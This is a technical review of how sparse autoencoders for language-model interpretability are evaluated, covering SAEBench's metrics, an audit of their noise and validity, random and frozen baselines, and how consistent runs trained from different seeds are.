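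The first Gemma Scope release is also evidence against undertraining as the explanation. Its SAEs trained for much longer and have up to a million latents, but wider ones still had better loss recovered and automated interpretability and worse absorption, SCR and TPP. For most architectures, then, a user who picks the widest SAE for its standard scores should expect it to be worse at isolating general concepts than a narrower one.

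### The best L0 depends on the task

Karvonen and colleagues found no L0 that was best for everything:

- A low L0 often gives better automated interpretability scores.
- A moderate L0 sometimes works best for sparse probing and SCR. In the beta results, SCR usually peaked somewhere between 20 and 200.
- A high L0 gives better loss recovered, RAVEL and TPP scores, and less absorption. RAVEL and TPP favoured values above 400, well beyond the usual range.

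One suggested explanation is that a low L0 forces an SAE to pack several concepts into each active latent, which makes the concepts harder to separate. This doesn't explain why SCR and TPP scores are highest at such different L0 values, since the two metrics are built on almost the same idea. The best L0 for sparse probing also varied a good deal between layers of the same model.

As a compromise, Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150. *Beyond a Bag of Features* reports that the SAEs in Google DeepMind's second Gemma Scope release use a Matryoshka loss. Most of these SAEs have an L0 below 50, including the medium versions that Google DeepMind recommends to most users. A low L0 may be sensible for reading latents, but the big versions are probably a better starting point for editing facts with them. However, the 50 to 150 range comes from Gemma 2 2B and may not apply to the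 Gemma 3 models.

Many of the scores change with L0, so when two SAEs have different L0 values, a difference in their scores may come from sparsity rather than a better design. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new method train SAEs at several L0 values between 20 and 200, along with directly comparable baselines.

### Is a good curve at least necessary?

The results for Matryoshka, and for the five architectures that SAEBench barely distinguishes, strongly support Karvonen and colleagues' view that a good reconstruction-sparsity curve is not sufficient.

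A good curve of reconstruction error against L0 is necessary for a useful SAE only in a weak sense. An SAE that loses most of the activation can't help with concepts in the part it lost, and most SAEBench scores rose along with reconstruction early in training, reaching most of their final level within the first tenth of the tokens. But the SAE with the best curve isn't necessarily the best SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's hand-built SAE, which contained exactly the right features, had a much higher reconstruction error than a trained one at the same L0. It seems reasonable to use the curve to reject clearly broken SAEs and to ignore small differences among the rest.

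Karvonen and colleagues argue against combining the measures into a single score, because users want different things, the measures have different scales and amounts of noise, and any choice of weights would be arbitrary. At an L0 of 40, for example, Matryoshka and BatchTopK differ by 0.02 on explained variance and by 0.44 on absorption, so in a plain average absorption would contribute 22 times as much to the gap between them. Nobody has shown that absorption matters 22 times as much to users. Rescaling both measures would change the weights, but the new weights would be no easier to defend.

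### Limits of the benchmark

The labelled tests cover few concepts. SCR and TPP each use one dataset of biographies and one of Amazon reviews, and the absorption test uses only first letters. An SAE with 65,000 latents may have thousands that none of these tests involve. The tests also don't cover harmful requests or deception, so a good SAEBench result is at best indirect evidence about either.

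The models are small, and Karvonen and colleagues tested their own SAEs at only one layer of each model. Scores for the Gemma Scope SAEs varied substantially between layers of the same model. In the beta results, wider SAEs were strictly worse at sparse probing in an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, and the results for later layers were mixed.

SAEBench is also designed to compare SAEs with each other, so it doesn't settle whether to use one at all. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler or supervised methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks, which they kept to cover a wider range of abilities. On RAVEL, a supervised method that wasn't restricted to an SAE's latents scored 0.87, while Chanin measured 0.71 for a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents. In sparse probing, SAEs clearly beat a probe on the same number of raw activation entries, which scored 0.65, but that baseline is weak because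 single entries rarely represent one concept. The same Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.72 with one latent and 0.85 with five, while a linear probe on the full activation of a different model, Pythia-1B, scored 0.94 on SAEBench's probing tasks.

Another problem with SCR as a test of usefulness is that SAEBench chooses the gender latents with a probe trained on gender labels. Switching off those latents is most attractive in the case Marks described, where nobody has such labels. Karvonen and colleagues defend the probe as a shortcut by pointing out that the resulting scores correlate strongly with those obtained when a language model picks the latents. But someone who had gender labels could train the classifier on a balanced set of biographies and would not need an SAE.

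## How reliable are the benchmark scores themselves?

Most SAEBench scores can distinguish very different SAEs, but few can distinguish close variants of one design. Two of the measures, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), are poor guides to quality at their usual settings. The main evidence is a May 2026 audit by Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, which covers SCR, TPP, RAVEL, automated interpretability, sparse probing, and sae-probes. Sae-probes is a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes each probe more carefully.

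### Scoring the same SAE five times

Scores on these tests depend partly on chance, for example on which latents a test samples. Chanin ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed, so any spread in the scores was noise.

The spread determines how large a gap between two SAEs has to be before it means anything. If one score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s. With s known exactly, a gap would need to be 1.96 times that to pass the usual 95% test. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so the multiplier rises to 2.78:

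smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

For sae-probes with five latents, s is 0.002, so the smallest reliable difference is about 0.008. If one SAE scores 0.800 and another 0.805, a researcher who ran the test once on each can't tell which is better.

| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
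| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

TPP is the noisiest of these metrics relative to the size of its scores. With SAEBench's usual 20 latents removed, the SAE scored 0.045 with a standard deviation of 0.016. The smallest reliable difference is therefore 0.063, which is larger than the score itself.

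RAVEL's overall score has a standard deviation of 0.001, much smaller than those of the two scores it averages. The standard deviation is 0.019 for changing the intended fact and 0.018 for leaving other facts alone. If the two scores varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. Their variations must therefore nearly cancel, so that runs scoring higher on one tend to score lower on the other. Someone who cares mainly about changing the intended fact needs a gap of 0.075 in that score.

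Chanin found a similar pattern on three more SAEs, for Gemma 2 2B, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, but the noise in a given score could differ by a factor of about two, so the thresholds are rules of thumb. Averaging several runs of each SAE lowers the thresholds. Chanin's formula gives about 2.3s for three runs and 1.5s for five, although the paper's text gives 1.6s and 1.0s.

### Following the scores through training

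Chanin next asked whether scores rise as an SAE trains. Two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, with an L0 of 50 or 100, trained on 1.5 billion tokens of Gemma 2 2B activations, and Chanin scored them at regular points along the way. Reconstruction error fell, while sae-probes, sparse probing, automated interpretability and the overall RAVEL score rose. SCR and TPP often moved the wrong way:

- With 50 or more latents removed, both scores fell for all four SAEs.
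- With 10 removed, TPP rose for all four, but SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. One of them lost 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the run, which is three times the smallest reliable difference.

This is a problem only if training makes SAEs better at separating concepts, which isn't certain. Absorption increased with training in SAEBench's beta results, and a measure of concept separation should fall when absorption rises. That might explain why SCR with 10 latents removed fell for the BatchTopK SAEs but not for the Matryoshka SAEs, which resist absorption. But it doesn't explain why TPP rises or falls depending on how many latents the test removes.

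Researchers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike than these four. Chanin therefore trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used, with three training seeds per variant. For each of 34 scores, Chanin calculated what share of the variation came from the variant, what share from the training seed, and what share from when the score was measured. In simulations of pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials.

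Only seven of the 34 scores passed that mark. Chanin calls four of them reconstruction metrics: mean squared error, explained variance, the cosine similarity between original and rebuilt activations, and the share of live latents. The first three measure nearly the same thing, so seven is a generous count, and the share of live latents doesn't measure reconstruction. The other three scores that passed were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five, and the overall RAVEL score. The model's loss with the SAE spliced in and the automated interpretability score each reached only 16%.

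For SCR with 20 latents removed, the variant accounted for 15% of the variation in scores and the training seed for 68%. Retraining the same variant with a different seed therefore changed the score more than switching variants did. This matters for SAEBench because it has no repeated training runs. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* counts 252 SAEs in it, one for each combination of architecture, width, model and target L0.

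Noise also limits how well any standard score could predict a benchmark result. Among the Matryoshka variants, only about a quarter of the variation in sae-probes scores reflects real differences between SAEs, so even a perfect measure of those differences would have a correlation of only about √0.25 = 0.5 with the scores. When standard scores fail to predict small differences on SAEBench, noise in the benchmark may be part of the reason.

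### Checking the scores against known features

A steady score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also used data with known features. *SynthSAEBench* generates artificial activations of 768 numbers each from 16,384 features, with about 34 features active at a time. The most common features are active on up to 40% of inputs and the rarest on about 0.05%. Two-thirds of the features belong to trees of parents and children, as in Bussmann and colleagues' artificial data, and siblings are never active together.

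Because the features are known, two measures can compare an SAE with the truth:

- GT-MCC pairs latents with true features, one to one, so that their directions match as closely as possible overall. It is the average absolute cosine between the paired directions.
- GT-F1 measures whether latents fire at the right times. For each latent and its best-matching feature, precision P is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall R is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. The score is the average of 2PR ÷ (P + R).

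A latent can score well on GT-MCC and badly on F1. Suppose its direction exactly matches the feature's, and it fires on all 100 inputs that contain the feature but also on 300 that don't. It contributes a perfect 1 to GT-MCC, but its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.25, so its F1 is only 0.4.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, covering five architectures and seven values of L0, and built artificial versions of three tests. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means a test ranked the SAEs in the same order as the true measure and −1 means it ranked them in the reverse order. Ranges in the table cover different kinds of probing task.

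| Test | Correlation with GT-MCC | Correlation with GT-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.48 to 0.70 | 0.31 to 0.52 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | 0.49 to 0.87 | −0.22 to 0.51 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing tracks the quality of the directions fairly well, but it tracks firing less well because the probe has its own threshold, which can filter out weak, mistaken firings. A good probing score is therefore limited evidence about a latent that someone plans to use directly as an alarm. Probing scores can also be too close to the maximum to distinguish SAEs well. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, while GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

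On SCR with 10 latents removed, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs beat a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the 4,096 most common features, even though the metric looks about as good as sparse probing in the table. This is plausibly because a perfect SAE stores a concept in one latent, so removing ten deletes nine others that the classifier may need. The metric's correlation also ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the artificial data, though each variant had only five trained SAEs. In a related comparison, raising the batch size used to train the probes from 16 to 64 lowered the correlation from 0.79 to 0.54.

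SCR and TPP do test the directions of latents, which the probing measures ignore. Chanin shuffled the directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent fired as before but added another latent's direction to the reconstruction. Sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability scores barely changed, because they depend only on when latents fire. SCR fell from 0.21 to about zero, and RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29. RAVEL can replace SCR and TPP as a check on directions, but SAEBench's version works only with Gemma 2 2B.

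### Which of SAEBench's conclusions survive

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. The strongest evidence against SCR comes from removing 500 latents, and Karvonen and colleagues had warned that their patterns break down at that number. At 20 latents, SCR correlated positively with GT-MCC on the artificial data. But neither measure is reliable at that setting either, since TPP is mostly noise and SCR fell during training for both BatchTopK SAEs.

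Without the two measures, SAEBench's main conclusions look like this:

| Conclusion | Remaining support |
|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAEs separate concepts best at a typical L0 | Absorption and RAVEL, with weaker support from sparse probing |
| ReLU SAEs are generally the weakest | Loss recovered, absorption and RAVEL |
| Most architectures separate concepts less well as they get wider | Absorption |
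| Matryoshka SAEs get better at separating concepts as they get wider | None, since their absorption gets slightly worse |
| A high L0 helps to separate concepts | RAVEL and absorption |
| A moderate L0 is best for removing spurious correlations | None |

The case for Matryoshka SAEs remains good, because their lead in *SynthSAEBench* doesn't depend on any of SAEBench's tests. But even in *SynthSAEBench*, their average F1 peaked at about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for linear probes trained on the 4,096 most common features. The claim that their advantage over other architectures grows with width also still holds, because absorption gets much worse in the others as width increases.

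SAEBench found that several architectures are hard to tell apart. That result is now more ambiguous, because the SAEs may be equally good or the tests may be too noisy to show which is better.

### Why the most stable number can still mislead

Reconstruction error was the most stable metric in the audit. Among the four SAEs with different architectures and L0, the spread in error was 14 times the fluctuation between checkpoints. The same ratio was 5 to 7 for sae-probes and 1.8 for automated interpretability. The ranking of the Matryoshka variants by error was the same for all three training seeds.

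But the variant with the fewest nested dictionaries per step came first in that ranking, while a different variant consistently scored best on sae-probes with five latents. Two stable measures can rank different SAEs first, so stability alone doesn't show which SAE is best. Chanin rates the validity of the reconstruction measures as "high" but gives no supporting correlation. The Matching Pursuit SAEs in *SynthSAEBench* are a counterexample, since they explained more of the variance as features overlapped more, yet their GT-MCC and GT-F1 fell.

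*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why reconstruction error can miss such failures. In an autoencoder with no sparsity rule, whose latents can take negative values, two latents with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild any point in a plane with zero error, and so can two with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). If a concept lies along (1, 0), the first pair stores it in one latent, while the second spreads it across both, with values of 0.6 and −0.8. A sparsity rule would penalise the second arrangement in this example, but it doesn't guarantee the right directions in general.

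Gupte and colleagues also observed this kind of failure in practice. They repeatedly trained Pythia-160M on its own output and adapted an SAE to each new version. Adapting the SAE mostly restored reconstruction, and probes that used all its latents recovered too, but probes limited to the top few latents did not. The information was still there but less concentrated in individual latents. Results on Gemma 2 2B varied between layers and measures.

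Reconstruction can also level off before the latents stabilize. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) reports that, with limited training compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between directions from different seeds was within 1.5% of that expected between random directions.

### Gaps in the audit and later practice

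The noise test covered three families of language model, but the training test used only Gemma 2 2B. The third test used artificial data from one design and a few variants of it. The data are built on the assumption that every feature is a straight direction, and nobody knows how closely the features' overlaps and correlations resemble those in a real model. Neither RAVEL nor automated interpretability could be tested this way, because both need real language. RAVEL's good results therefore show that it is repeatable and can distinguish SAEs, but not that it tracks the true features.

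Chanin didn't test SAEBench's unlearning measure, which needs chat models, or its absorption measure, which diagnoses one fault instead of scoring overall quality. Omitting absorption matters more for SAEBench's rankings, because the case for Matryoshka SAEs relies heavily on that measure.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the audit, and researchers since May 2026 have differed in which benchmarks they rely on. In August, *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* still treated a higher TPP score as evidence of a better SAE. In November, Gupte and colleagues kept SCR and TPP as supporting evidence but made sparse probing their main measure. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026), which Chanin co-wrote, relied instead on RAVEL, *SynthSAEBench* and Kantamneni and colleagues' version of sparse probing. Its new method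 beat the SAEs it was compared with on both language-model tests, and the method's scores kept improving up to about 524,000 latents, while the other SAEs' scores mostly levelled off.

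## Do good scores show that an autoencoder has found the model's own features?

Good scores are weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. SAEs with partly random weights score almost as well as fully trained ones on some tests, and SAEs with similar scores often contain different latents. The scores still carry some information, because an entirely random SAE does clearly worse on most tests.

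### Recovering known features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested feature recovery on artificial activations of 100 numbers each. The researchers built each activation from about 20 active features out of 3,200, all with random directions. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so its settings matched the data.

When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. In a second test, the most common features appeared on about 1 input in 16 and the rarest on about 1 in 300,000. All four architectures explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%.

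The SAEs in the second test found almost only the most common features, which explains how they could reconstruct so much. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature appearances, and the most common 43% for about 99%. So TopK missed little that matters on a typical input. But most of the features it missed appear on fewer than 1 input in 1,000, and many safety-relevant concepts may be that rare too.

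The researchers argue that features would be even harder to recover from real activations, because real features are correlated and theirs were independent. But their data may be harder than real activations in another way, because its active features may interfere more with one another. With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, the other 19 together typically disturb the reading of one feature by about √(19 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.44 of its own strength. With 160 active in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, the figure would be about 0.26. The 7% to 9% result therefore proves that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well while recovering features poorly, but it is not an estimate of recovery in language models.

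These results also don't show that TopK is the best architecture. The researchers attribute its success to its strict limit on active latents, but they found no similar advantage on real activations. TopK also came first in their tests on *SynthSAEBench*, and Matryoshka came last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that Matryoshka latents matched the true features best on that benchmark, but the two studies used different training settings and measures of recovery.

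A latent can have the right direction and still have no causal effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that, in a toy model, up to 77% of the latents that matched true features in a poor SAE were causally inert. In an excellent SAE, 9% were inert, including some that matched almost perfectly.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

Nobody has a list of a real model's features, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also took an indirect approach. The researchers prevented parts of an SAE from learning and checked whether its scores fell. They trained three handicapped versions:

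- The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions. Only the encoder, which decides when latents fire, can learn.
- The frozen encoder keeps random reading directions. Training can adjust each latent's threshold and the direction it writes, but not the pattern it responds to.
- The soft-frozen decoder can change its directions a little. After each training step, any direction whose cosine with its random start has fallen below 0.8 moves back to that limit.

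The table shows BatchTopK results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. All the figures except interpretability are averages over three seeds.

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.88 | Not stated | About 30% of latents above 0.7 |
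| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched the fully trained SAE on everything. The paper's summary says that the baselines match fully trained SAEs on probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72), but the probing score comes from the baseline with a frozen decoder and the RAVEL score from the one with a soft-frozen decoder.

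The two fully frozen versions explain much less variance. Most of the frozen encoder's latents scored no more than 0.7 on interpretability, in a balanced test where guessing would score 0.5. The frozen decoder scored 0.55 on RAVEL, but an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 because it would preserve every other fact.

The same problem affects the researchers' replications. At a later layer of Gemma 2 2B and in Llama 3 8B, every SAE, including the trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on RAVEL. These similar scores show only that none of the SAEs could edit facts well.

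The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With only three seeds, a non-significant gap isn't good evidence that two SAEs are equal.

The frozen decoder did better on one-latent probing than on any other test. The researchers plausibly suggest that this is because, among tens of thousands of latents, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and the probe uses labels to find them.

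### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest baseline, but it can learn more than its name suggests. Write r for a latent's random starting direction and u for any direction at right angles to it, both of length one. The rule allows the latent to move to

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

This direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the starting direction and 0.6 with u. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1 ÷ √2,304 ≈ 0.02, and even the best of 73,728 random directions usually reaches only about 0.09 with a given feature. A cosine of 0.6 is far higher, so the latent has learned a great deal. Its encoder can also learn exactly when to fire, and automated interpretability depends only on when the latent fires.

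The researchers calculate that the chance of a given feature lying close to any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out an exact match, but a latent can be useful without matching a feature exactly.

They also tried stricter limits. The second column below is the highest cosine that a latent can reach with a direction at right angles to its start:

| Minimum cosine with random start | Highest cosine with a new direction | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | RAVEL |
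|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The frozen decoder in this table had uniformly random directions. The one in the earlier table reconstructed better because its directions followed the spread of real activations, so they contained some information about the model from the start.

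The soft-frozen results show that RAVEL barely distinguishes freely learned directions from directions that remain mostly random, which is a serious weakness in a test of whether an SAE has found the right directions. They don't show that random directions are as good as learned ones, because most of the drop in explained variance and RAVEL comes in the last row, when the latents lose their remaining freedom.

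Ordinary SAEs may have a milder form of the same problem. In one JumpReLU SAE, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, when most of the latents' directions were still close to their random starts. It rose only to 0.86 by the end of training.

### An entirely random SAE

Chanin ran a simpler control in the audit of SAEBench. Starting from a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, Chanin replaced all its weights with random ones and set a single threshold so that L0 stayed at about 125. Some of the tests were smaller than SAEBench's usual versions, so these scores are comparable only with each other:

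| Test | Trained SAE | Random SAE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.744 | 0.114 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.745 | 0.136 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.694 | 0.096 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.291 | 0.406 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.208 | −0.002 | 0.210 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.046 | 0.002 | 0.044 |

The trained SAE did better in all six comparisons. Only the TPP result is doubtful, because the trained SAE's score had a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs.

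The random SAE scored 0.744 on sparse probing, which is high for latents that have learned nothing. Guessing would score about 0.5, so the random SAE achieved roughly two-thirds of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Random latents still contain information about the activation, and the probe can pick the five most helpful out of 16,000. The random SAE's interpretability score of 0.694 means less, since a judge that always answered "no" would do about as well.

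### SAEs for untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered copies of each. One copy had the model's weights from before training. Two others had random weights of the same overall size as the trained ones, though one of these kept the trained tables that convert tokens to and from activations. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token.

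In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction quality was often similar too. The gap in interpretability was wider in small models. This fits an earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer model, where the scores clearly separated trained from random. Loss recovered isn't useful for this comparison, because a randomised model predicts text very poorly with or without the SAE.

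The scores may be similar because random layers preserve sparse structure already present in the token activations. Suppose these activations are sums of a few directions, x = Dz, where z lists which features are present and D holds their directions. A layer with random weights W turns this into Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an SAE can still find latents that respond to particular words. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy data that random layers can make activations look sparser than they were, and they left open which effect matters more.

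An SAE for an untrained model can still describe the model's activations accurately. If a latent fires on the word "file", a description saying so is correct even if the model has learned nothing about files. The description's score doesn't show whether the latent represents something the model learned.

A measure of how many different tokens activate a latent did separate the models. Let pᵢ be the share of a latent's total firing that falls on token i in its top examples. Then

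entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight has an entropy of ln 8 ≈ 2.1. In trained models, average entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if latents there represent more abstract concepts. In randomised models, it tended to stay low. But high entropy alone isn't a sign of quality, since the noise control had it too.

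Other researchers accepted the results but disputed what they implied for SAEs. In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Leo Gao, who worked on the OpenAI study, blamed the evaluation methods and expected latents from random models to look much worse on inspection. Another participant pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest to describe, and that the paper's appendix showed only single-token latents from random models. Someone quoted Anthropic's 2023 experiment with random weights, in which researchers couldn't make sense of the latents that weren't tied to single tokens.

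In the latest version of the paper, from January 2026, Heap and colleagues largely agree. They say that average interpretability scores can't establish that SAEs learn anything extra from trained models, but they explicitly don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra. They also cite a study of chess models in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. This is some evidence that SAEs can find what a model has learned, at least where researchers know what to look for.

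### Agreement between training runs

If an SAE finds the model's own features, a second SAE trained on the same data should find most of them again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by training SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, so that the directions matched as closely as possible. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

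By this standard, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, and two with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Agreement was lower for SAEs that were wider or had more active latents, and it increased with longer training. ReLU and Gated SAEs were more consistent than TopK SAEs.

There seems to be a core of latents that most runs find, along with many that rarely recur. Across nine SAEs, Paulo and Belrose found that about 35% of latents appeared in only one. If every latent had a 42% chance of turning up in any other run, only 0.58⁸ ≈ 1% would be missing from all eight others. One innocent explanation for the differences between runs is that the model has more features than the SAE has latents, so each run finds a different selection, but the data don't fit random selection from a common pool.

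Many of the latents that don't recur are still interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87, but the latent matched to it in the other SAE was almost unrelated. So an interpretable latent can be a product of one training run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up activations in a useful way but doesn't provide a definitive list of features. They also learned from Google DeepMind that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, so similarities among them are weaker evidence than they appear.

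Two later results make the disagreement less worrying. Delisle and Tan's small penalty on firing strengths made the most important latents far more consistent, so some of the disagreement comes from the training method. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that stable latents account for most of the SAE's performance in reconstruction and prediction. Unstable latents individually have little effect and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. As a group, they tend to cover the same small region of activation space in every run, even though their individual directions differ. This overlap is reassuring about the SAE as a whole, but not about the meaning of any single unstable latent.

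Benchmark scores don't reveal this instability. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. Many SAEBench scores were already close to the 500-million-token result. For one ReLU SAE, loss recovered was 99.3% with 5 million tokens and 99.5% with 500 million. The shares of latents that matched the larger run, by Paulo and Belrose's standard, were much lower for Gemma 2 2B:

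| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The lowest figure understates the agreement because the threshold is strict. At 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of BatchTopK latents, but the directions usually weren't close enough to meet the threshold. Some of the remaining disagreement may also be unrelated to the amount of data, since Paulo and Belrose found only 30% to 42% agreement between SAEs trained on identical data.

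### What a baseline adds to a reported score

A baseline shows how much of a score an SAE could get without finding the model's features. Different baselines remove different things:

| Baseline | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Random SAE with the same L0 | What training the SAE added |
| SAE with a frozen encoder or decoder | What learning in that half added |
| SAE for a randomised copy of the model | What the model's training added to structure already in the text |
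| SAE trained from another seed | How much individual latents depend on chance |

Measures of agreement need a baseline too. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, a random direction's closest match among 33,000 other random directions has a cosine of about 0.15, so an average similarity of 0.2 between two SAEs would show little agreement. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends comparing every such figure with the value for random directions, and checking separately whether the latents fire on the same new texts. In its experiments, with longer training, the directions came to agree before the firing patterns did.

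*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends training all three frozen versions alongside any new design, with several seeds where possible, and comparing the gap on each test separately. Each of the paper's SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so this is feasible for academic work but takes a lot of compute for very wide SAEs. A random SAE needs no training beyond setting a threshold, so even the largest laboratories could report one with every release. Beating it wouldn't prove that the latents are the model's own features, since an SAE with heavy feature absorption could easily do so. But the baseline would help readers interpret a probing accuracy of 0.86, for example, by showing that random weights score 0.74.

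## Do the scores predict how well autoencoders detect harmful requests and other concepts?

The standard scores are poor predictors of how well an SAE detects concepts. L0 is a partial exception. A higher L0 usually helps detection, even though researchers often treat a lower one as better. Most SAEs detect concepts less well than a linear probe on the raw activations. Whether an SAE outperforms the probe seems to depend more on the SAE's training text than on its scores.

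### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the largest comparison. Their 113 yes-or-no tasks range from whether an athlete plays basketball to whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. They recorded Gemma 2 9B's activation on the last token of each text and passed it through Gemma Scope SAEs. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents, chosen as in SAEBench. They compared these probes with five methods that work on raw activations: logistic regression (the usual linear probe), regression on the activations' main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

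Someone who tries many SAE probes and reports the best test result will sometimes beat other methods by luck. The researchers therefore asked whether a practitioner would benefit from adding SAE probes to the available methods. For each task, they trained every available method, picked the one with the highest AUC on validation data, and evaluated it on separate test data. They did this with the five raw-activation methods alone, then again with SAE probes added.

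Having an extra method to choose from can lower test performance. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. A practitioner who chooses by validation score switches to the SAE probe and scores 0.02 lower on the test data.

With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. This didn't surprise the researchers, who had expected SAE probes to help mainly when good training data is scarce. They tried four harder conditions:

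- Little data, with as few as two training examples.
- Imbalance, with one class making up as little as 5% of the examples.
- Label noise, with up to half of the training labels flipped.
- Shifted data, with altered test texts for eight tasks. Some were translations, for example, and others replaced historical figures with cartoon characters.

Adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance when data was scarce or classes were imbalanced. In the other two conditions, validation data would have been misleading, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. Logistic regression did better on average in both.

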